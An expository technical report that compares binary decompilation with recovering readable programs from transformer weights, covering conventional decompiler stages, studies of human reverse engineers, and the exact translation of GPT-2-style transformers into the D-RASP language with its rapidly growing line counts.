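# What binary decompilation teaches about recovering programs from neural network weights

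## What it means to decompile a binary and to decompile a network

Binary decompilation recovers readable source code from a compiled program. Security analysts use it to study malware and to look for vulnerabilities in software whose source they lack, and engineers use it to understand old systems whose source is lost. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the practice back to the 1960s, when Maurice Halstead worked on a decompiler called D-Neliac.

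Network decompilation is much newer than binary decompilation. It is the attempt to turn the weights of a trained neural network, the numbers (often billions) set during training, into a program that a person can read and a computer can run. Researchers took the word "decompilation" from the work on binaries, so this section starts there.

### From source code to a binary and back

Source code is the text that a programmer writes. The following function, in the language C, adds up the decimal digits of an unsigned (that is, non-negative) integer, so that 407 gives 11:

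```c
unsigned digit_sum(unsigned n) {
    unsigned total = 0;
    while (n > 0) {
        total += n % 10;   /* add the last digit */
        n = n / 10;        /* then drop it */
    }
    return total;
}
```

The expression `n % 10` gives the remainder after dividing `n` by ten, which is its last digit, and `n / 10` uses whole-number division to remove that digit.

A processor cannot run this text. A compiler, such as GCC or Clang, translates it into machine code, the numerically encoded instructions of one family of processors, and packs the instructions together with the program's data into a file called a binary. Between source and machine code the compiler passes through one or more intermediate representations, forms of the program that are convenient for analysis. Assembly language is a written notation for machine code, roughly one line per instruction. A plain translation of `digit_sum`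 for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set, looks like this:

```
      mov   w1, #0
      mov   w3, #10
      cbz   w0, done
loop: udiv  w2, w0, w3
      msub  w4, w2, w3, w0
      add   w1, w1, w4
      mov   w0, w2
      cbnz  w0, loop
done: mov   w0, w1
      ret
```

Here `w0` to `w4` are registers, storage slots inside the processor that hold 32 bits each. By convention the caller leaves the argument in `w0` and collects the result from the same place. The `udiv` instruction divides by ten. The `msub` instruction multiplies the quotient by ten again and subtracts it from the old number, which leaves the last digit, and `cbnz` jumps back for another round unless `w0` has reached zero. (A compiler with its optimizations switched on would get rid of the division too.)

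The arithmetic, the constant 10, the starting value 0 and the order of the steps have survived. The loop survives only as a backward jump. The remainder operator has disappeared because AArch64 has no instruction for it. The type `unsigned` is reflected only in the 32-bit registers and the choice of `udiv` over its signed counterpart `sdiv`. The comments and the names `n` and `total` are gone. The name `digit_sum` may remain, since compilers normally leave a table of function names in the file for linkers and debuggers, but vendors often ship a stripped binary, from which that table has been deleted.

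Larger programs lose more information when compiled. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies, points out that a data structure may appear in the binary only as memory accesses at certain offsets. Even the outline of a function has to be inferred. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small C function that calls two others. The calling convention reveals which registers might carry arguments, but not whether they hold integers, pointers or parts of something larger. The function's final `return finish(y)` compiles to a bare jump, which the decompiler has to recognize as a call.

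Conventional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays reverse compilation using rules and program analysis. They decode the instructions, lift them into an intermediate representation, reconstruct the control flow, infer types, and output C-like pseudocode that often does not compile.

### Three goals

Let $s$ be the source, $C$ the compiler and $x = C(s)$ the binary. A decompiler $D$ takes $x$ and returns a program $s' = D(x)$ that should behave as $s$ does.

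Because $C$ is many-to-one, $D$ cannot recover $s$ by computing an inverse. A programmer could have written `n != 0` instead of `n > 0` (the same test for an unsigned number), a `for` loop instead of the `while`, or `n - 10 * (n / 10)` instead of `n % 10`, and any of these could compile to the ten instructions above. *Superset Decompilation* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the ambiguity to particular steps of compilation. Register allocation puts many variables into one physical slot, and converting structured code into a line of instructions replaces loops and conditionals with jumps. The paper also gives the example of two integers side by side in memory, which the source may have declared as a structure with two fields or an array of length two. The accesses look alike in both cases, and a better tool cannot recover information that is absent from $x$.

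So a decompiler cannot in general recover the original source, though it may guess it. A language model trained on a lot of C might well print `digit_sum` and `total` for the listing above, but it would be inferring those names from similar code by other programmers, since a stripped binary contains neither name.

Recovering an equivalent source is a more modest goal, and it can be defined. The strictest test is to compile $s'$ and check that the bytes match, so that $C(s') = x$. Burk and colleagues, in work that Abusabha and Hwang review, call this "perfect decompilation". If the compiler is correct, passing this test guarantees equivalence, but equivalent programs can fail it. For example, a version of `digit_sum` that calls itself on `n / 10` instead of looping gives the same sums but will usually compile to different instructions. Priya and colleagues therefore call a decompilation sound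 if the assembly also exhibits every defined observable behavior of the recovered program. They consider only defined behavior because C leaves the outcome of some operations, such as signed integer overflow, undefined. Successful compilation alone is far weaker evidence of equivalence. Liu and colleagues got 93% recompilability on the GNU core utilities, the standard command-line tools of Linux, but the resulting programs passed only 7% of the accompanying test suite.

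Decompiled code should also be readable, which is the reason for decompiling in the first place, but nobody has defined readability as precisely as equivalence. Equivalence alone is easy to achieve. One could paste the bytes of $x$ into a C array, add an emulator for the processor, and have a C program that behaves exactly like the binary but is no easier to understand. Readable code that isn't equivalent misleads the reader. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) found that language models produce clean, idiomatic C that can pass every test supplied with a function and still behave differently from the original on other legitimate inputs. In practice people want both properties, and *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of decompilation with language models, states the practical goal in those terms.

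### Transformers, and a language for them

Researchers mostly try to decompile transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Most later work builds on the account of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns the token at each position $i$ into a vector $x_i$, called an embedding, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer reads the vectors and adds its result to them, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream, and think of it as the channel that carries information between layers.

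The layers contain two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. In a language model, where each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, a head adds to position $i$ the quantity

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

in which the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies from position $j$ and in what form, and the coefficients $A_{ij}$ determine how much it takes from each. The coefficients are positive, sum to one over $j$, and come from a comparison of $x_i$ with each $x_j$ by way of two further matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer the network converts the final vectors into scores for the possible next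 tokens.

The matrices are the weights, which stay fixed after training. The vectors $x_i$ and the intermediate values the network computes from them are the activations, which change with the input.

C is a poor language in which to write down what such a machine does. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, proposed a better one, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, or RASP. Its variables are sequences with one value per position. Elementwise operations, such as adding two sequences, play the part of MLPs. The pair `select` and `aggregate` plays the part of an attention head: `select` marks which positions each position should look at, and `aggregate` averages the values found there. If a number arrives as a row of digits, one per token, its digit sum takes two lines:

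```
all_positions = select(1, 1, ==)
digit_sum     = length * aggregate(all_positions, tokens)
```

For the input 4, 0, 7, the average is 11/3, and multiplying by the length, 3, gives 11. Unlike the C version, this program has no loop. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot repeat a step until some condition holds, so RASP has no loops that depend on the input. The natural program for a task therefore depends on the machine that runs it.

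Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that translates RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer, by way of an intermediate language that they liken to assembly. Each RASP variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. Their running example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It compiles to a model with a 14-dimensional residual stream in which one attention head and one MLP layer perform all the computation. Nobody would deploy such a model, but researchers can check an interpretation method against it because they know the right answer in advance. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still used compiled RASP programs as test material.

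### Olah's correspondence

The idea that a network resembles a binary owes much of its currency to Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic and one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks. In June 2022 Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set the two side by side:

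| Ordinary programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Binary | Parameters (weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

The table has no row for source code because a trained network never had any, as Olah notes in the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. One goal of binary decompilation, recovering the original source, therefore doesn't apply to networks. The remaining goal is a readable program that is equivalent to the network. Researchers usually measure equivalence by match accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the extracted program gives the same answers as the network.

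Olah uses the analogy mainly to make an argument about dimensionality. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with the size of the input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ different inputs of only ten tokens, so nobody can understand the network by examining its behavior case by case. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but Olah argues that even the realistic ones are too many, since an arbitrary object could be entering any natural photograph from any side. Studying toy networks with small inputs, or explaining behavior only near a single input, avoids the problem but leaves the general question unanswered.

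Yet programmers often understand programs with enormous input spaces. The function `digit_sum` accepts more than four billion arguments, and a reader who has followed its few lines knows what it does with all of them. Code describes behavior, and its length does not grow with the number of inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of everything it does, and Olah hopes people can learn to read it. He concedes that hundreds of billions of parameters are a lot to read, but notes that a compiled operating system is also long and that reverse engineers often come to understand such programs eventually.

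This is a reason to look at the weights as well as the inputs and outputs, but it does not show that any particular network's weights have a readable form. Code is readable when one can understand its parts separately, and that takes more than a list of instructions. The line `add w1, w1, w4` means little until one has worked out that `w1` holds the running total and `w4` the latest digit. Olah argues that, similarly, one can understand a weight only by knowing what the activations it connects represent. This requires breaking the activations into parts that can be understood one at a time, and he calls finding such parts arguably the central task of the field.

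Such a piece is usually called a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. A common example is a car detector in an image network. Olah admits that the definition is hard to get right. If any function of the input counted as a feature, so would an arbitrary blend of "car" and "cat", which is the kind of blend a reverse engineer wants to separate.

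### Three things that go by similar names

"Neural decompilation" most often means using a neural network to decompile an ordinary binary. The network takes the binary, or pseudocode that a conventional decompiler has produced from it, and outputs source code. Abusabha and Hwang date the modern form to 2018, when Katz and colleagues treated decompilation as translation and trained a recurrent network on short snippets of assembly. Of the 394 primary studies of decompilation that Shimane and colleagues classified, 117 rely on machine learning. Today the network is usually a language model, either trained to decompile or just prompted to.

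A separate line of work recovers networks from executables. Companies that put a model on a phone or another small device often run it through a deep learning compiler, which turns each operator of the network, such as a convolution, into a machine-code function. Somebody who copies the file may want the model back. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that recovers it. The tool extracts the functions with Ghidra, then has a language model read the decompiled code and observes the program as it runs, to identify which operator each function implements and with what settings. It then rebuilds the network's graph and weights. The tool was tested on 96 executables made from 12 common models. From the 88 that kept their weights at full precision, it recovered models nearly identical to the originals. The models recovered from the other 8, whose weights the compiler had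 quantized, or rounded to save space, averaged 72% top-1 accuracy.

Their paper points out that any valid input is enough to observe the program, because every input runs through the whole model. This makes networks in general easier to observe than ordinary programs, which take different branches for different inputs and may leave most of their code unexecuted in a single run.

NeuroDeX, however, outputs a file of weights in a standard framework, which is no more intelligible than the model was before the company compiled it. Network decompilation starts from such weights and tries to recover a program. Paper titles do not always make this distinction clear. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024), for example, decompiles transformers. This report compares the recovery of source code from machine code, by both conventional and learned decompilers, with the recovery of programs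 from weights.

The clearest instance of the latter is *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), which translates small trained transformers into a dialect of RASP called D-RASP. Tracr goes from program to weights, and Huang and colleagues note that the opposite direction, from a trained transformer to a compact program, had remained open. They distinguish the resulting program from a circuit, the more familiar product of mechanistic interpretability. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for some behavior, and researchers usually find circuits for inputs of one length and one template. A program has to state what happens at every length, as the two-line digit sum does.

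## Deciding how much of the program to recover

Reverse engineers seldom want the whole program that a decompiler, as defined so far, returns. Neel Nanda writes in *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, his notes from a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona, that this surprised him because he had thought full decompilation was the goal. Program files range from a few megabytes to hundreds, and Yona considers a complete, rigorous reconstruction a waste of time. He tries to learn what he needs while translating as few instructions as possible.

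### Working from a question

In one of Yona's examples, an analyst wants to find where Photoshop checks its serial number. Entering a wrong number produces a pop-up, which a Windows program has to display through an operating system function called `MessageBoxA`. The analyst sets a breakpoint on every call to this function so that a debugger will halt the program there, then enters a wrong number and sees where it halts. The call stack, which lists the function calls still in progress, shows how the program reached the pop-up. The check is probably somewhere along that route, so the analyst doesn't need to read the rest of Photoshop.

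Dynamic analysis means watching a program run, and static analysis means reading the binary without running it. In static analysis, Yona looks for characteristic patterns, or motifs. For example, image decompression does a lot of floating-point multiplication, while most code does little. If the code that handles incoming images calls a large block of this arithmetic, the block is very likely the decompressor. The call alone would be weak evidence, since plenty of code uses an image after it is loaded. The analyst then tests such a guess on inputs where the program would behave differently if a rival guess were right.

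Yona says beginners tend to follow every variable from place to place and never switch to working from the top down. He still thinks low-level knowledge is necessary, because an expert has to understand registers and loops well enough to stop thinking about them.

### What studies of practitioners found

Yona's account agrees with *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), in which the researchers watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace a recent job. The paper describes three phases. Engineers get an overview, scan the parts that look promising, and then run small experiments to settle particular questions, which usually sends them back to scanning. Fifteen of the 16 began by listing the text strings in the binary and the system and library functions it calls. Thirteen tested their hypotheses by running the code. Some read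 line by line when the code was simple or hard to run, but the researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines that way. One participant used Yona's trick after getting a pop-up about the limits of the free version. He searched the disassembly for the pop-up's text, expecting the license check to be nearby.

The participants chose their own examples and demonstrated work they had already done, so the study is better evidence of what experts do than of how often they do it. *RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) measured behavior directly by having 39 novices and 33 experts solve two exercises in an online disassembler. The disassembler blurred everything except the basic block (a run of instructions with no branching inside it) under the mouse. In 272 hours of recordings, experts visited fewer blocks than novices and dismissed 22% of the blocks they did visit in under two seconds.

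How much an expert skips depends on the size of the program. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs of 26 functions each. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) later re-examined the recordings in *Humans vs. Machines*. They found that the median best performer on each program had opened more than 90% of the functions, and that most of the best performers' views were of functions they had already seen. At about 450 lines of source, an expert has little reason to skip anything.

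Basque and colleagues mainly studied help from language models. Each participant had a model for one program and not for the other, and graders scored their written explanations. With a model, novices gained understanding about 98% faster, measured in points per minute, which put them level with the experts. The experts' rate barely changed. Both groups recovered more names, types and comments with a model (84 per program instead of 54 for experts, 67 instead of 41 for novices), but only the items that people had recovered by hand correlated with higher scores. The correlation doesn't prove that recovering a name by hand produces understanding, but it suggests that the amount of annotation is a poor measure of how well someone understands a program.

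That experiment used models of the GPT-4o generation. Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to newer models working alone, and three of them (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) scored within one point of the ten best humans on a scale of seven. They took about 11 minutes per program, while the humans had taken 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other. On one of the programs, 82% of the models' moves were jumps between functions with no direct call between them, compared with 7% of the humans' moves, and the models rarely revisited code. The source code of both programs had been public, so some of the models may have seen it in training.

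A reader that can fit a whole program in its context has less need to choose which parts to read. But Doria and colleagues also decompiled 4,000 real binaries and found that the output exceeded a million-token context window for 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows applications. The three strong models also read less of each program when given its original source code instead of pseudocode. They opened 65% of the functions in one program, down from 89%, and 33% in the other, down from 73%, and understood both programs as well as before.

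People can recover a whole program exactly if it is small. *Decomperson* (Burk, Pagani and colleagues, 2022) describes a 24-hour competition in perfect decompilation, the exact match described earlier. The organizers provided 23 binaries, averaging about 65 lines of source, along with the right compiler and settings. The 188 players made 35,530 submissions, of which 8,400 passed all the tests and 329 matched exactly, counting one per team and binary. Players found exact matches for 22 of the binaries. On the remaining one, the two leading teams passed every test and matched at least 90% of the assembly. One of those teams missed an exact match only because it had written zeros into a structure explicitly and stored the structure slightly differently, which changed the compiler's choice of registers.

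Once a program compiled, even these players usually improved one function until it matched or they got stuck, and 82% of the compiling edits that the researchers could classify changed only one function. The extra work gained them precision. Burk and colleagues point out that source code specifies what happens when a list is empty, which the summary "this function averages a list of integers" leaves open.

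### The tools underneath

A security engineer who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering replied to Nanda's notes that Yona had left something out. He argued that manual work on binaries is feasible only because decades of tool-building have automated the lower-level analysis. Before an analyst starts, a program such as IDA, Ghidra or Binary Ninja has spent minutes or hours analyzing the binary automatically. Besides producing pseudocode, it has graphed how control and data move through the program, and it may have recognized that a complicated sequence of optimized instructions just copies a string. The engineer thought interpretability had more to learn from this automation than from the habits of the people who use it, though he admitted some bias because automation was his specialty. Yona doubted that graph representations had needed decades of tooling, but he agreed that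 they were probably the most important step and liked the idea of building something like IDA for neural networks.

Experiments by Doria and colleagues support the engineer's view. They put the whole program into the prompt instead of having the model fetch it one function at a time. Using IDA's pseudocode, this raised the average score of models with publicly downloadable weights by 2.7 points out of seven on one program and 1.4 on the other. Using disassembly produced no significant gain, although disassembly contains the same program.

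The engineer added that tools should let the analyst drop to a lower level at any time, or show two levels side by side, because the higher one may be wrong. One participant in Votipka and colleagues' study spent most of his time in the Hex-Rays decompiler because it "is only wrong in specific ways". When it printed an apparent infinite loop, he suspected the decompiler, since programmers rarely write them. Conventional decompilers also tend to use placeholder types such as `undefined4` to mark what they could not work out. Liu and colleagues tested language models as decompilers and found that the models replace these gaps with plausible inventions, so the output doesn't show the analyst where to check the lower level.

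Nobody yet knows what specific errors network decompilers make. A reader of an extracted RASP program would want to trace any line to the attention head or MLP behind it and see what the translation left out.

### Finding a foothold in a network

The serial-number trick works because a binary has a fixed, documented interface to the operating system. A program must call the operating system to open a file, contact a server or display a window, and the functions for doing so have published names and meanings. These calls remain in the compiled binary, as do most strings.

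A network also has a border, but a much narrower one, made up of the input tokens and the scores for possible output tokens, both of which are readable. All of the network's behavior shows up in the same list of scores, so there is no equivalent of a breakpoint that fires only when the program rejects a serial number. Tracing which parts ran does not help much either. In a binary, a trace rules out code that did not execute as a cause of what happened on that run, but an ordinary transformer runs in full on every input, so a trace rules out nothing.

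The analyst can still work backward from the scores. The final vector at a position is the sum of the token's embedding $e$ and the outputs $h_c$ of all the components $c$, as described above. If $u_t$ is the row of the output matrix that belongs to token $t$, then, leaving aside a normalization step that many models apply before it, the score for $t$ is

$$u_t \cdot \Big(e + \sum_c h_c\Big) = u_t \cdot e + \sum_c u_t \cdot h_c .$$

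Each component has its own term in the sum, and a large term means that the component directly promoted $t$. A call stack gives roughly the same information about a pop-up, but it lists the whole chain of callers, while the sum shows only the last link. A head that passed information to a later head may therefore have a term near zero.

Researchers find the earlier links by changing a component's output and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Ablation replaces the output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Patching replaces it with the component's output on a different input. For example, a researcher records a component's output on "Paris is the capital of", inserts it into the run on "Rome is the capital of", and checks whether the answer moves from Italy toward France. If it does, that component carries information about the city. Reverse engineers make similar changes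 to binaries. One malware analyst in the study by Votipka and colleagues changed a program's debugger check so that it always came out negative.

Interventions are easier to make on networks than on binaries. A researcher who has the weights can read and overwrite any activation on any input, whereas another participant in that study could not readily run his binary because it came from a cheap camera. But the results are harder to interpret. If two heads do the same job, removing either may change nothing, even though the job matters. Zeroing a component's output can also put later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the damage reveals little about what the component normally does.

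A larger problem is the lack of known patterns and representations. An analyst who sees floating-point multiplication in image code knows that an image has a height, a width and pixels, and how programs usually store them. Yona called this the big disanalogy, because software represents its input in standard ways, while finding the representation in a network is much of the work. Nanda suggests collecting patterns by training a toy model on the behavior of interest, working out how the model produces it, and scanning the real network for the same pattern. He would count a match as evidence but not proof, since the large network may produce the behavior another way.

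### When part of the program is enough

Recovering part of a program is enough to show that it contains a particular function, bug or mechanism. To test the claim that a certain function checks the serial number, an analyst can change that function and see whether the program accepts a wrong number, without reading the rest of the code. The same is true of claims that a particular input triggers a bug, or that an attention head copies a name from earlier in the sentence on the prompts tested.

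Showing that a program never does something requires recovering more of it, though not always all of it. One of Votipka and colleagues' participants wanted to know whether a system program could be made to read a variable before anything had been written to it. He checked all four paths through the one function that was supposed to fill the variable. Two wrote to it, and the other two returned −1, which made the main program exit before the read. The faulty read was therefore impossible. He could establish this while ignoring every instruction that neither wrote to the variable nor affected the return value, because the control flow graph lists all the paths.

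The calls a binary makes to outside code support similar arguments. If no code in a program can reach a network call, the program cannot send data over the network, whatever else it does. The list of imported functions does not prove this by itself, since malware often looks up functions by name at runtime, but analysts know to check for that.

Transformers have no such list of paths and no separate exit for the behavior being checked. Suppose an analyst has recovered part of a network and wants to show that it never ranks a forbidden token first. Let $d(x)$ be the lead of the best permitted token over the forbidden one on input $x$, and write $d(x) = p(x) + r(x)$, where $p$ is the lead predicted from the recovered part and $r$ is the unexplained remainder. The claim holds if, for some positive margin $m$, $p(x) \ge m$ and $|r(x)| < m$ on every input. A small average remainder is not enough,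 because the forbidden behavior could occur on the few inputs where the remainder is large.

Testing cannot close this gap. If a million random inputs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn the same way would fail. But if three particular tokens in fixed positions trigger the behavior, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, uniformly random text will contain the trigger only about once in $10^{14}$ tries.

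Recovering the whole program helps only as far as the recovered program is faithful. When Liu and colleagues ran language-model decompilers on functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, up to a tenth of the outputs no longer produced the crash that had revealed the flaw. An auditor who read only those outputs would have found nothing wrong. Automatically pruning a program extracted from a network carries the same risk. It removes whatever makes little difference on the inputs used for pruning, so it can remove a behavior that few of those inputs trigger.

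## Translating exactly first, then simplifying

A recovered program is only as trustworthy as the steps that produced it. Some decompiler steps rewrite the program into an equivalent form, while others rely on guesses.

### The steps of a conventional decompiler

To decompile `digit_sum`, the ten-instruction function from the first section, a decompiler first has to find it in the stripped binary. The file's headers mark the regions that hold executable code, but compilers also put data there, such as the tables of addresses behind `switch` statements. A byte looks the same whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. On x86 processors, even the boundaries between instructions are ambiguous, because instructions vary in length. For example, the bytes `B8 C3 90 90 90` form one instruction that loads a number into a register. If the decompiler starts at the second byte instead, it reads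 a return followed by three instructions that do nothing.

Decompilers commonly start at the program's entry point and follow every jump and call, decoding only the bytes that execution can reach. This method can miss code when the program computes the target of a jump while it runs. No algorithm can determine in every case which bytes a program will execute, so decompilers add heuristics, such as searching the remaining bytes for instructions that compilers usually put at the start of a function.

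Disassembly is exact if it begins from a correct starting point, because the tool only has to look up each bit pattern in the processor's manual. Lifting then replaces each instruction with simpler operations in the intermediate representation that spell out all of its effects. This step is also exact if the tool's developers described every instruction correctly. For example, `msub w4, w2, w3, w0` becomes a multiplication, a subtraction, and an operation that clears the upper half of the 64-bit register containing `w4`. An x86 addition also sets several status flags, so the lifter has to include operations that set them.

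The decompiler then divides the code into basic blocks and links them in a control flow graph. `digit_sum` has three blocks: the setup, the loop body (which has an edge back to itself) and the return. The graph is exact where jumps have fixed targets. At a computed jump, the decompiler has to work out how many entries the address table has, usually by finding the comparison that guards the jump. It may also have to guess where a function ends or whether a call ever returns.

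Data-flow analysis traces each value from the operation that produced it to the operations that use it. Here `w3` always holds 10, so the decompiler can substitute the constant and express `w4` as `w0 - (w0 / 10) * 10`. It can also delete any operation whose result is unused, which removes most flag updates on x86. These changes preserve behavior as long as the decompiler has accounted for everything that could read or write a value. That is feasible for registers but hard for memory, where a store through an unknown pointer could change almost anything. Decompilers commonly assume that such a store doesn't change unrelated local variables, and that called functions preserve the registers the calling convention requires them to.

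Next, the decompiler has to turn the graph into loops and conditionals. The loop in `digit_sum` tests its condition at the end, and a separate test before the loop decides whether to enter it. Both check whether the number is zero, so the decompiler can merge them into one `while`. If no pattern fits, it can print a `goto`, which is ugly but correct. The decompiler needs heuristics to choose among equivalent forms, but a bad choice only makes the code harder to read.

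Decompilers also recognize idioms, which are instruction sequences that compilers habitually produce for a familiar operation. One is `n - (n / 10) * 10`, which always equals `n % 10` for unsigned integers. Another is an inlined string copy. Given `strcpy(buf, "hello")`, a compiler may omit the call and store the five letters and the terminating zero directly, as the numbers `0x6C6C6568` and `0x006F`. A decompiler with a rule for this pattern prints `strcpy(buf, "hello")`. The program writes the same six bytes either way, although the original source might have assigned those two numbers to integer fields instead of copying a string.

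For `digit_sum`, a tool like Ghidra would end up with something close to this:

```c
uint FUN_00100754(uint param_1) {
    uint uVar1 = 0;
    while (param_1 != 0) {
        uVar1 = uVar1 + param_1 % 10;
        param_1 = param_1 / 10;
    }
    return uVar1;
}
```

Apart from types and names, then, most of the guessing happens early, when the decompiler decides what the code is.

### A version of RASP with softmax

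Huang and colleagues follow a similar order with a trained transformer, rewriting all of it in a more readable language before simplifying it. The original RASP was unsuitable for an exact rewrite because its `select` either marks a position or doesn't, whereas a trained attention head gives every position some weight. Their dialect, D-RASP, keeps the softmax, which turns a head's scores into positive weights that sum to one.

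Every D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position $i$, `token` holds a vector with one entry per symbol in the vocabulary. The entry is 1 for the symbol at that position and 0 for every other symbol. `pos` encodes the position's number in the same way. The program builds everything else using four operations.

The operation `select` takes two variables $u$ and $v$ and a matrix $M$, and gives each pair of positions a score:

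$$\alpha(i,j) = u(i)^\top M\, v(j), \qquad j \le i .$$

Here $u$ supplies the query, which is the position that receives information, and $v$ supplies the key, which is the position that may provide it. A simpler form, $\alpha(i,j) = b\,v(j)$ with a row vector $b$, favors the same keys for every query.

The operation `aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, turns the sums into weights, and averages a variable $w$ with them:

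$$w'(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, w(j), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_r \alpha_r(i,j)\big)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp\big(\sum_r \alpha_r(i,k)\big)} .$$

The operation `element_wise_op` applies a function $f$ at each position separately, giving $v(i) = f(v_1(i), \dots, v_m(i))$. The function is part of the program and can be anything, including a learned MLP. The operation `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible output symbol, $p(i) = M v(i)$, or adds a constant vector of scores. The program sums these scores and applies a softmax to predict the next symbol. For tasks where several symbols may legally come next, it instead applies a sigmoid to each symbol's score separately.

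Because $M$ and $f$ can be arbitrary, a program in this language can be exact but unreadable. The matrices are still easier to interpret than raw weights, as the translation of a single attention head shows.

### One head becomes four selectors

Before the first layer, the vector at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. With the embeddings as the columns of two matrices $E$ and $P$, this is

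$$x_i = E\,\mathrm{token}(i) + P\,\mathrm{pos}(i) .$$

A head scores the pair $(i,j)$ by computing $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$. Substituting the sum on both sides and multiplying out gives four terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathrm{token}(i)^\top \big[E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E\big]\, \mathrm{token}(j) \;+\; \mathrm{token}(i)^\top \big[E^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\big]\, \mathrm{pos}(j) \\
+\;&\mathrm{pos}(i)^\top \big[P^\top W_Q^\top W_K E\big]\, \mathrm{token}(j) \;+\; \mathrm{pos}(i)^\top \big[P^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\big]\, \mathrm{pos}(j) .
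\end{aligned}
$$

Each term is a `select`, with the bracketed matrix as its $M$. The matrix in the first term has a row for every query symbol and a column for every key symbol, so one entry might give how strongly the letter `a` attends to an earlier `b`. The matrix in the last term does the same for pairs of positions. The dimensions of the residual stream, which usually mean nothing individually, no longer appear. Elhage and colleagues had already multiplied out weights this way to analyze attention-only transformers.

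The head uses the same weights $A_{ij}$ for everything it copies, so its output splits too. One `aggregate` averages `token`, another averages `pos`, and the original output is a fixed linear combination of the two. The coefficients move into the matrices of whatever reads the result.

An MLP becomes a single `element_wise_op` that takes all the variables available at that point as input, because it is nonlinear and can't be multiplied out. After a first layer with $H$ heads, the residual stream is a linear combination of $2 + 2H + 1$ variables (the two initial ones, two per head and one for the MLP). The next layer multiplies out all of these in the same way.

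Huang and colleagues prove by induction over the layers that if a transformer is built like GPT-2 and its layer normalization can be made linear, some D-RASP program produces the same output as the transformer on every input. The program's parameters follow explicitly from the transformer's weights, and the residual stream at each layer is a linear function of the program's variables.

Layer normalization is a rescaling that GPT-2 applies before each attention block, before each MLP and once before the output. It subtracts from a vector $x$ the mean of its entries $\bar x$ and divides by their standard deviation. The assumption is that a constant can stand in for the division:

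$$\frac{x - \bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; (x - \bar x)\,\gamma' + \beta .$$

The divisor on the left depends on the whole vector, so normalizing a sum differs from summing the normalized parts, and the expansion into four terms fails. The operation on the right is linear apart from a fixed offset, so the surrounding matrices can absorb it.

The theorem requires the two sides to be equal, which an ordinary trained network doesn't guarantee. Baroni and colleagues (2025) found that language models can be fine-tuned to satisfy this assumption with little loss of performance. Huang and colleagues cite this result but don't do this fine-tuning. They leave the attention and embedding weights as they are, fit the constants, and check whether the network still gives the same answers often enough. If it doesn't, decompilation stops. Every network they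 failed to decompile failed this check.

### Why the exact program is so long

The translation gives each head a `select` for every ordered pair of variables it reads and an `aggregate` for every variable. With $v$ variables, that is $v^2 + v$ lines per head. After a layer's $H$ heads, there are $v(1 + H)$ variables. Splitting each MLP into functions of one variable, a step described below, doubles that number. With four heads and this split, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten and the number of lines per head by about a hundred.

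Huang and colleagues give the line count as a short function. Worked through for a network with four layers of four heads, it yields:

| Part of the network | Variables at the start | Lines added |
|---|---:|---:|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |
| Total | | 16,201,616 |

A one-layer network with four heads needs 56 lines, 34 for the layer and 22 for the output. The smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 heads, would need more than $10^{32}$ lines.

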